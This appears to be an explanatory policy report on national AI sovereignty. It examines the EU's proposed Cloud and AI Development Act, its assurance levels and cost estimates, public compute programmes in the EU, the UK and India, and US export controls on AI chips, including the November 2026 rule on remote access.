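Yew and colleagues compare today's AI suppliers with the American and British oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Under concession agreements, host governments gave these companies exclusive rights to land, and so gave up a good deal of control over their own territory. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to take a resource that was already there, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one. But Yew and colleagues argue that a company that brings AI may also take something away, such as valuable data.

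The three levels help in judging the products on offer. Microsoft has promised to keep European customers' data in Europe, but this doesn't change who owns the data centres or who makes the chips. A cloud that Nvidia is building with Deutsche Telekom puts a German company in charge but still needs American chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concluded that they can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

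Governments also have commercial reasons to use the word. The Trump administration has promoted American exports as a way for other countries to build "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds this ironic because many countries want sovereignty in order to rely less on the United States. CNAS (2026) notes that the chips, leading models and cloud services would remain American even in data centres that local companies built and ran.

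CNAS (2026) found in August that most governments had given up on building a competitive model from scratch and were largely adapting American ones. This leaves them less dependent than renting from a foreign cloud would. If the developer has released the model's weights and a country keeps a copy on its own machines, nobody can take that copy back, though the developer can refuse to release the next version.

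### Is full autonomy possible for anyone but the United States and China?

Other critics take the goal seriously but think almost no state can reach it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* calls the position of all other states the "N-2 problem", because only those two can currently achieve autonomy in every part of AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, also says complete autonomy is unattainable for middle powers and advises them to specialise, align with a larger power, share resources or hedge between suppliers.

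These critics are right about self-sufficiency, and may even be too generous to the two leading countries, which also depend on imports. Their argument is weaker against the other two aims, because a country doesn't need its own chip industry to pass an AI law or to sign contracts with two cloud companies instead of one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

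Hedging can still mean giving up some legal authority in exchange for access. Malaysia uses both American and Chinese clouds, according to Tech Policy Press, so it has an alternative if either country's providers withdraw. But this also gives two foreign governments a legal claim on its providers. A country that used only domestic providers would avoid this, though its computing might be slower or more expensive.

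Assured access also depends on whether the supplier's promises are credible. The Stanford memo reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable model strengthened their fear of a "kill switch". The Portulans Institute proposes that countries pool a small amount of computing power that they control. This would not match the best American systems, but it could make their dependence reversible and give them some leverage to enforce their own AI rules, because a supplier can ignore a government that has no alternative.

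How much capacity that requires depends on the use. The Stanford memo separates uses for which a "good enough" model will do from those that need a frontier model, and says that governments often haven't worked out which of their uses belong in each group. A tax office that sorts letters with an older model could keep doing so on a modest domestic cluster, but a cyber-defence agency that needs the most capable model available would find it much harder to replace.

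## How do governments use compute policy to gain autonomy, and at what cost?

A government that wants assured access to AI can own or subsidise computing capacity for chosen users (public compute), write conditions into public contracts, or pay for chip factories and data centres at home. It can also share capacity with allies or sign long-term contracts with foreign suppliers. Each option reduces one kind of dependence but leaves others.

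| Instrument | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | On cloud companies' prices and goodwill | On foreign chips |
| Procurement rules | On foreign-controlled services in government | On the same services in private business |
| Data-centre subsidies | On computing abroad | On foreign operators and chips |
| Chip-factory subsidies | On factories abroad | On imported designs, machines and materials |
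| Pooled capacity | On any single outside supplier | On the allies |
| Long-term access contracts | On a supplier's short-term prices and stock | On the supplier's home government |

Long-term contracts are the quickest to arrange. A ministry that reserves chips for five years has some protection against shortages and price rises. But if the supplier's own government ordered it to stop, the supplier would probably obey, and the contract might excuse it from paying damages.

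Chip subsidies are the slowest way to gain autonomy. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for the EU to have a 20% share of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the European Commission's forecast was 11.7%. The Commission has since proposed a successor, Chips Act 2.0, alongside the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which covers data centres and cloud services.

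### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would do

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, combines several of these instruments. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three non-European companies hold more than 70%. The Commission wants to double the European share to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

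It also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, estimates current capacity at 12 gigawatts and expected capacity at 32 to 60 gigawatts, at a cost of €300 billion by 2036. Member states would set up "acceleration zones", where a single baseline permit would cover most of what a new data centre needs. Developers would get any remaining permits within 12 months of submitting a complete application.

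More capacity in the zones would not necessarily give Europe more autonomy. Governments would have to allocate resources there on non-discriminatory terms, so American companies could build much of the new capacity. Europe would then have more AI chips on its territory without owning a larger share of them.

The act deals directly with foreign control in its "Autonomy" part, which sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table draws on summaries in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* and *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

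| Level | Main requirement | Who checks it | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data in the EU | The provider itself | Yes |
| 2 | Safeguards against foreign control, and openness about the software supply chain | An independent auditor | Yes, with suitable safeguards |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
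| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, free from foreign interference | An independent auditor | No |

The top level does not cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips. The act does favour European hardware elsewhere. For example, a data centre that uses European chips is more likely to qualify as a "strategic project".

Under Article 18, the Commission could let providers from a non-EU country apply for level 3. That country must not be able to make a provider disrupt its service, enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise, or withhold state-of-the-art technology. It must also open its market and public contracts to European providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the US CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American companies. American export controls could be another obstacle.

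### How the rules would work for a public hospital

Every public body would have to use a cloud service of at least level 1. Within a year of the act entering into force, and every two years after that, each government would also have to identify public activities that help preserve public order, in sectors such as health, energy, policing and defence. It would assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule a choice it considered inappropriate.

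Suppose a public hospital stores its records with an American cloud company, and the hospital's government decides that the records need level 3. The hospital would normally have to move them within 12 months. When buying a service, it could make an exception if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Article 30 gives no figure for "disproportionate", so a reluctant hospital could argue for an exception.

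Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would also have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European industry, though this credit alone could not decide the contract. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* reports that only 15 of 120 points would go to this contribution, which would help a European company in a close contest but not one with a much worse offer.

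The act's duties fall mainly on the public sector, but Article 31 could extend them to private companies in critical sectors such as banking, energy and transport. These companies could voluntarily carry out similar assessments. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory and specify what companies must do about the risks they find, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains.

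### The Parliament's draft report

Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, lead the European Parliament's work on the act and want to go further. Their draft report, presented on 11 November 2026, would require private companies in critical sectors to assess their cloud services from the start. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, by the British trade association techUK, quotes an amendment that limits the resulting duties to critical activities. For example, a power company might need a level 3 service to control its grid but could keep its payroll anywhere.

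The draft would also create a common EU list of which sectors belong at which level, instead of leaving that decision to each country. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two members fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing" under the Commission's version. In that version, the authorities in the country where a provider has its main establishment would be responsible for recognising it. Other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle disputes, but a provider would still have a reason to establish itself where the authorities were most lenient.

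None of this is law yet. Parliament's committees expect to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April. Parliament must then agree a text with the member states' governments. Mondaq reports that the target for adoption is late 2027. On that timetable, governments would finish their first risk assessments around the end of 2028, and some public bodies would still be moving their systems a year later.

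### Would it cost €18 billion or €115 billion?

The Commission's upper estimate of the act's cost is €18 billion over ten years. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, estimates the cost at €115 billion. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* notes that CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for ECIPE's study. Amazon and Google would lose business if the rules were strict, so the study's assumptions need careful checking.

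According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, ECIPE reached its central figure by assuming that 20% of the affected computing work will need level 3 or 4 and that the Commission will use Article 31 to cover 25% of the private cloud services it could reach. With narrower use of the rules, ECIPE's total falls to €35.6 billion, and with wider use it rises to €233 billion.

Private companies account for about €80 billion of the central figure. Without them, the total would be about €35 billion, roughly twice the Commission's upper estimate instead of six times. The dispute is therefore largely about a power the Commission may never use. The Parliament's draft makes ECIPE's wider scope more plausible but would limit the duties to critical activities.

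ECIPE also argues that moving to a new cloud involves much more than copying files. Organisations often build their software around one provider's databases and security tools, and would have to rewrite and test it. ECIPE puts this work at €79.1 billion, or 69% of the total, and adds €34 billion for higher cloud prices. Agence Europe reports that the Commission estimated the cost of moving systems at €620 million to €4 billion over three years from 2030. The two estimates cover different organisations and years, but that explains only part of the gap. ECIPE is right that rewriting software is expensive, though organisations replace some of their software every decade anyway.

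ECIPE also counts costs from 2027, before the act is likely to apply. Some organisations may start preparing early, but most would have little reason to do so before governments assign the levels.

The Commission's estimate also deserves scrutiny, because the Commission wants its proposal to pass. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality-control body, gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion, according to the board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board accepted a later version in May 2026 but still asked for improvements. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) claims that the benefits outweigh the costs, partly because most costs occur once while several benefits recur, but it gives no totals in euros for either.

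ECIPE puts no price on the benefits of security and resilience, so its figure cannot show whether the act is worthwhile. A simple test would be:

chance of a cut-off × damage the act would prevent > cost of the act

Suppose losing access to American clouds would cost Europe €1 trillion and the act would prevent all of that damage. At a cost of €115 billion, the act would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off over the decade was above 11.5%. At €18 billion, the chance would only have to be above 1.8%. Nobody knows how likely a cut-off is or how much damage it would do, and the act would prevent only part of that damage. Protection against foreign court orders would be a separate benefit.

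Critics of ECIPE reply that dependence has costs too. Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe* says Europeans already pay American cloud companies well over €11.5 billion a year, more than the yearly average of ECIPE's figure. That comparison is weak because the money buys computing that Europeans would otherwise have to buy elsewhere. The cost of dependence is the higher prices or worse terms that customers accept because they can't easily leave, plus the risk of losing the service.

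The costs would also vary by country. ECIPE found that services that can meet levels 3 and 4 are mostly in France and Germany, so smaller countries might have to buy from abroad at higher prices. An Estonian ministry that replaced an American provider with a French one would gain the protection of EU law but would still rely on a foreign company.

### The opposite criticism: too little would change

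Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open digital infrastructure, thinks the act is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to create a European alternative. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 because they don't meet the "public order" test. American companies could keep serving these activities from data centres in Europe, and could probably serve level 2 as well.

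Warso and Irion also warn that the levels could become a ceiling. A city that wanted a European cloud for its schools might struggle to justify a higher level if schools did not count as a matter of public order. Warso and Irion would let public bodies choose higher levels more freely, make using several providers the default, include hardware in the assessment, and require a public consultation before the Commission recognised a non-EU country.

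ECIPE and Open Future can't both be right about the same version of the act. If most activities stay at level 1 and American companies can still supply level 2, few public bodies will have to switch providers and the cost will be far below €115 billion. The Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4. With Open Future's figure for level 1, that leaves about 29% for levels 2 and 3. The cost depends mostly on how that share is split between the two levels, which will be decided by risk assessments that governments have not yet carried out.

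ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, raises a third objection. It accepts reducing dependence as a legitimate aim but thinks the highest levels confuse sovereignty with insulation, which it says is unrealistic for the most important cloud and AI services. That is a good reason to keep level 4 for a few uses, but a weaker objection to the act as a whole, since the Commission expects almost all public services to use lower levels.

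### What "sovereign" products protect against

Gartner, a consultancy, expects European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure to triple between 2025 and 2027, according to ITPro. American companies are adapting to this demand. Their products have similar names but protect customers against different risks.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud stores data only in Europe and keeps its systems separate from Amazon's other cloud regions. Microsoft and Google make similar promises. These arrangements reduce the risk that data will leave Europe by accident or that a fault elsewhere will interrupt the service. But the CLOUD Act still applies to all three companies. Mondaq expects services with European governance, European staff and strong encryption to reach level 2 and perhaps level 3, depending on how the EU applies the criteria.

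Some products put a European company in charge of American technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France. An American order to Google would not directly bind S3NS, and Google's staff would not run the machines. But S3NS would still need updates from Google, and without them its service would gradually become outdated and less secure.

Nvidia mostly sells chips, networking equipment and software to local companies that run their own data centres. These companies own the machines but still depend on Nvidia for software updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips.

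### Public compute in the EU, the United Kingdom and India

Users of public compute include start-ups, universities and AI safety researchers. The programmes differ most in who owns the machines and how much computing one user can get. The figures come from announcements by the governments and EU bodies concerned, mostly from 2025 and early 2026.

| Programme | Capacity | Users | Conditions of access | Status |
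|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 sites, built around shared supercomputers | Start-ups, smaller companies, researchers | By application, and free for many start-ups | Some sites running, others in preparation |
| EU AI gigafactories | About 100,000 advanced chips planned at each site | Developers of large models, industry, researchers | Public funders get some computing time, and operators sell the rest | Call for bids in July 2026 |
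| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol's Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies | Free, after a competitive application | Running, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips that private companies own | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Subsidised hire at about 65 rupees (under $1) per chip-hour | Running, with 20,000 more chips announced in February 2026 |

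A programme can have thousands of chips and still give each user very little computing time. EuroHPC, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, has a "fast lane" that grants start-ups up to 50,000 chip-hours. On H100s running at half their peak speed, this is about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The grant is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Larger projects must apply separately.

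India committed much more compute to a single company. In 2025 it chose Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly fewer than were used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This might produce a capable national model, but it leaves less compute for other users.

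India's programme mainly makes start-ups less dependent on market prices. Because the government pays private companies part of the hire charge instead of building its own data centres, the programme expanded faster, but the government has less control over the chips. A cloud company can't cut off access to the United Kingdom's public machines, but they are still vulnerable to changes in government. The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved plans for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project with £750 million in June 2025.

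Of these programmes, only the gigafactories are designed for frontier training. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about 23 days at half its peak speed. But the formal call for bids did not open until July 2026, so no developer can use such a site yet. By the time one opens, leading companies may have moved on to much larger clusters. The Cloud and AI Development Act would help by directing public compute to "frontier AI priority projects" that the Commission recognises.

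States can also share the computing capacity they already have. The act would create a "EuroCloud Federation", through which public bodies could lend each other idle cloud and data-centre capacity. The Commission expects an annual fee of about €75,000 per member at first, falling to about €30,000 as more join. Its revenue forecasts imply about 60 members early on and nearly 90 later. Sharing is a cheap way to use existing machines more fully, but members are least likely to have idle capacity in a crisis, when they all need it.

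### Electricity, water and money for new data centres

A country that moves its computing home also takes on the demand for electricity that comes with it. Data centres running at full load all year would use about 105 terawatt-hours (TWh) at 12 gigawatts of capacity, 280 TWh at 32 gigawatts and 526 TWh at 60 gigawatts. The last two amounts are about a tenth and a fifth of the roughly 2,700 TWh the EU generates a year. Actual use would be lower because data centres rarely run at full load.

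Data centres need a grid connection as well as enough electricity generation, and in Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy*, Solier says some projects have stalled because they can't get one. He would give priority to the projects that contribute most to their region instead of serving applicants in order. "Without energy sovereignty, we will never achieve technological sovereignty," he says. A data centre that runs on imported gas does leave its owner exposed to foreign suppliers, though it's easier to switch power sources than makers of frontier AI chips.

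Water use depends on the cooling system and the climate. Engineers measure it in litres per kilowatt-hour:

annual water use = annual electricity use × litres per kilowatt-hour

A 100-megawatt site at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. If it evaporates one litre of water per kilowatt-hour, it needs 876 million litres a year, about as much as 20,000 Europeans use at home. Closed cooling systems need far less water but often use more electricity, so they suit dry regions with plenty of power. Generating the electricity may also use water elsewhere.

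Governments will also struggle to pay for this themselves. In an answer to the European Parliament (2026), the Commission cited an estimate that Europe's investment gap in digital infrastructure is about €75 billion until 2030. Solier says public money will not be enough and wants to attract private investors. Some of the wealthiest investors are the American cloud companies that Europe is trying to depend on less.

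People who live near the data centres would bear much of the environmental harm, while users across Europe would share the benefits. The Commission's acceleration zones would speed up environmental assessments as well as permits, which could leave residents less time to object. Solier and van Lanschot want governments to inform local people before choosing a zone and make sure they benefit directly.

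## What do export controls on AI chips achieve, and for whom?

Europe's planned data centres will mostly run on American chips, and the US government uses export controls to decide who may receive them. These controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. It began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022. Since then it has also tried to cap sales to most other countries, made some sales to China possible, and restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

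### What the United States wanted to deny China

The 2022 rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused. When the bureau tightened the rule a year later, it explained that advanced AI could make military planning and decisions faster and more accurate, help with signals intelligence and jamming, and support facial recognition systems that violate human rights.

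Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official at the time, had two aims for the controls, according to WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. She wanted to limit China's access to "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future models might have, and to keep a "relative AI advantage" over China. A model that could help its user build a biological weapon would be dangerous in hostile hands however good American models were. The relative advantage, however, depends only on the gap between the two countries' AI, so the United States could also keep it by speeding up its own AI.

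The first version of the rule had a large gap. It covered chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. The H800 did AI calculations about as fast as the H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's power:

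TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The TPP is about the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip can process twice as many of them per second. Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China, as did some less powerful chips.

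That rule also covered Chinese companies' operations in other countries. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a licence is still required if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS has also tried to stop China from making its own substitutes. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

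### Quotas for most of the world, then licences for China

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. The closest US allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. Most other countries, including EU members such as Poland, would have had a quota.

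The quota was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In H100s, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS could double the quota for a government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. Small orders and approved data-centre operators had separate limits. Even so, the basic three-year quota was half the number of chips that the EU plans for a single AI gigafactory.

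The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations if they were closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret. This control addressed the spread of finished models, which chip controls can't prevent.

Industry objected strongly to the rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that it could "advantage the very rivals that the rule intends to constrain" (Export Compliance Daily), and Nvidia called it misguided. Foreign governments had reason to object too, since their national AI plans would have depended on an American quota. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether the quotas would have worked.

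In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory. BIS capped sales to China at half the volume that the maker sold to American customers and required checks against unauthorised remote access. President Trump had said a month earlier that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

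Allowing H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with the aim of denying it dangerous capabilities, since the chip is well suited to training large models. The policy fits better with the aim of keeping a relative advantage, because Nvidia's newer chips stayed off limits.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Chinese companies could also use American chips more simply, by renting them in data centres outside China. The October 2023 controls applied to chips sent "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether that included a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China collapsed.

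The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It has applied since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

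A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon.

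**The limit.** In H100s, 12 million TPP comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. By National Law Review's figures, 334 of Nvidia's B200s are enough, and they would fit in five 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. The new limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data centre with 20,000 chips can stay below it if most of its customers aren't restricted.

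A group of 758 H100s running at half its peak speed would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, and more than eight years to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The rule therefore prevents Chinese companies from renting a frontier cluster without a licence, but still lets them rent enough computing power to train many smaller models and run a lot of inference.

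The rule adds up a customer's computing across data centres that share resources and balance work between them, including those connected only digitally. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing the customer's chips among linked buildings.

A chip seller must find out what checks a data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The duty also covers some indirect uses. For example, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it would apply if an Indian company rented the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

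These checks reach foreign cloud companies, which the 2024 US know-your-customer proposal would not have covered directly. They work through chip sellers, because a data centre operator that refuses to answer may be unable to buy more chips.

If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Sellers must warn buyers about the licence requirement in advance.

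A data centre can exceed the limit if restricted companies use the computing only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content, and if BIS receives a report on the arrangement. A Chinese video company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Thailand to choose which clips to show, but not to generate new clips. The same chips can do both jobs, and the workload classifiers that providers have tested cannot reliably tell the two apart without other evidence.

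Data centres that already rent more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, but it has not explained what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists this among several open questions.

### Five new countries and the American exemption

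The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says the risk that someone will divert the chips is higher than normal in these countries. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026).

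Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence for those five countries if the supplier reports monthly what it shipped, to whom and where. The exemption applies only to that licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit on renting to restricted companies has no exception for American operators.

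The table shows how the two requirements combine for a shipment of 2,000 H100s to a new data centre.

| Owner and location | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia | 500 | No, if it reports the shipment |
| American company in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes, because of the customers |
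| German company in Germany | 500 | No |
| German company in Germany | 1,000 | Yes, because of the customers |
| Any company in the United States | 1,000 | No, because nobody has exported the chips |

The last row is surprising for a rule about Chinese access to American computing. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, so by its terms a Chinese company could still rent them. American authorities can at least inspect those sites and question their operators.

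Lawyers disagree about how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight describe the licence requirement for the UAE as new, whereas the Legal 500 article says the rule preserves the favourable treatment the UAE received in July. The July rule supports the second account. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the July rule kept an existing licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for UAE government agencies, some American AI companies and other approved recipients. Most other shipments to the UAE therefore still need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them. The limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies in the UAE.

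### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS claims that some of the renting was already illegal. On its current reading of the 2023 controls, sending chips "for" a Chinese company includes sending them to a data centre where that company uses more than half of the computing power. On that reading, a supplier would have needed a licence for a site with only 400 H100s if a Chinese company rented all of them. BIS advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves.

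That will have surprised companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale quotes guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict this kind of access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A company facing a penalty could cite both the guidance and BIS's support for the bill in court. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

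Even a doubtful legal claim may change what data centres do. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence, and a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon have an outdated product.

### How much computing do the controls take from China?

The November rule is too recent to judge by its results, since operators still have until February to apply for licences. The evidence on earlier controls is mixed, partly because nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without them.

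Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, which suggests that export controls have kept many chips out of China. But the estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that China could get a quarter of its AI compute by renting remote access to chips by the end of 2026. If the projection is right, ending all remote access would still leave China with three quarters of its compute.

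Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If rented chips were to make up a quarter of their total, these companies would have to rent about 330,000 more. Keeping each site just below the new limit would then take about 440 unlinked data centres, so companies could hardly preserve access on that scale by splitting orders. A project that needs only a few thousand chips would be much easier to hide or divide, though it would run less efficiently across unconnected sites.

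Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be a minor source of advanced chips for China or one of its main ones. Known cases involve fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

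The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, involve far larger sums. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that a longtime connection of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Huang resigned in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. According to the same report, the US government had wanted to put the company on a restricted list.

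These are press allegations, not a court's findings. Whether any law was broken also depends on what happened to the chips. Sending them secretly into China would have been smuggling, but many lawyers would have thought it legal to keep them in Southeast Asia and rent them to Chinese customers. Import figures for Malaysia or Singapore can't show whether chips were smuggled into China, rented to Chinese customers or bought to meet ordinary local demand. Location checks built into chips might help investigators find the smuggled ones, but would not reveal who was renting the rest.

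### Huawei, unsold H200s and DeepSeek

Chinese demand for the H200 has been weak since Washington began to consider licences for it. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and companies that could rent a B200 in Malaysia had little reason to buy an H200, which has less than half the B200's TPP. The November rule removes much of that rental option, so it could increase demand for both H200s and Huawei's chips. Because demand has been weak, the licences have neither given China much computing power nor restored Nvidia's Chinese market, and neither side's expectations about them have really been tested.

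Huawei's share of the Chinese market would have risen even if its output had stayed the same, because Nvidia was selling less. Its lead over Nvidia there does not by itself show that the controls created a competitor, though critics can cite it as evidence. Jensen Huang made a similar argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. It matters more whether Huawei can make enough good chips to replace the ones China can't buy, and that depends largely on the separate controls on chip-making equipment and memory.

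China's models show how much a developer can do with limited computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet it did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek's total of about 2.8 million chip-hours excludes earlier experiments. A company renting 757 H100s, just within the November limit, could supply that many chip-hours in about five months.

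This is strong evidence that chip controls can't reliably deny China a particular capability for long. It is weaker evidence that they can't preserve an American lead, because American developers can copy an efficient method and use it with many more chips. A company with too few chips may also run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if its best model scores well on tests.

### Security, safety and commercial advantage

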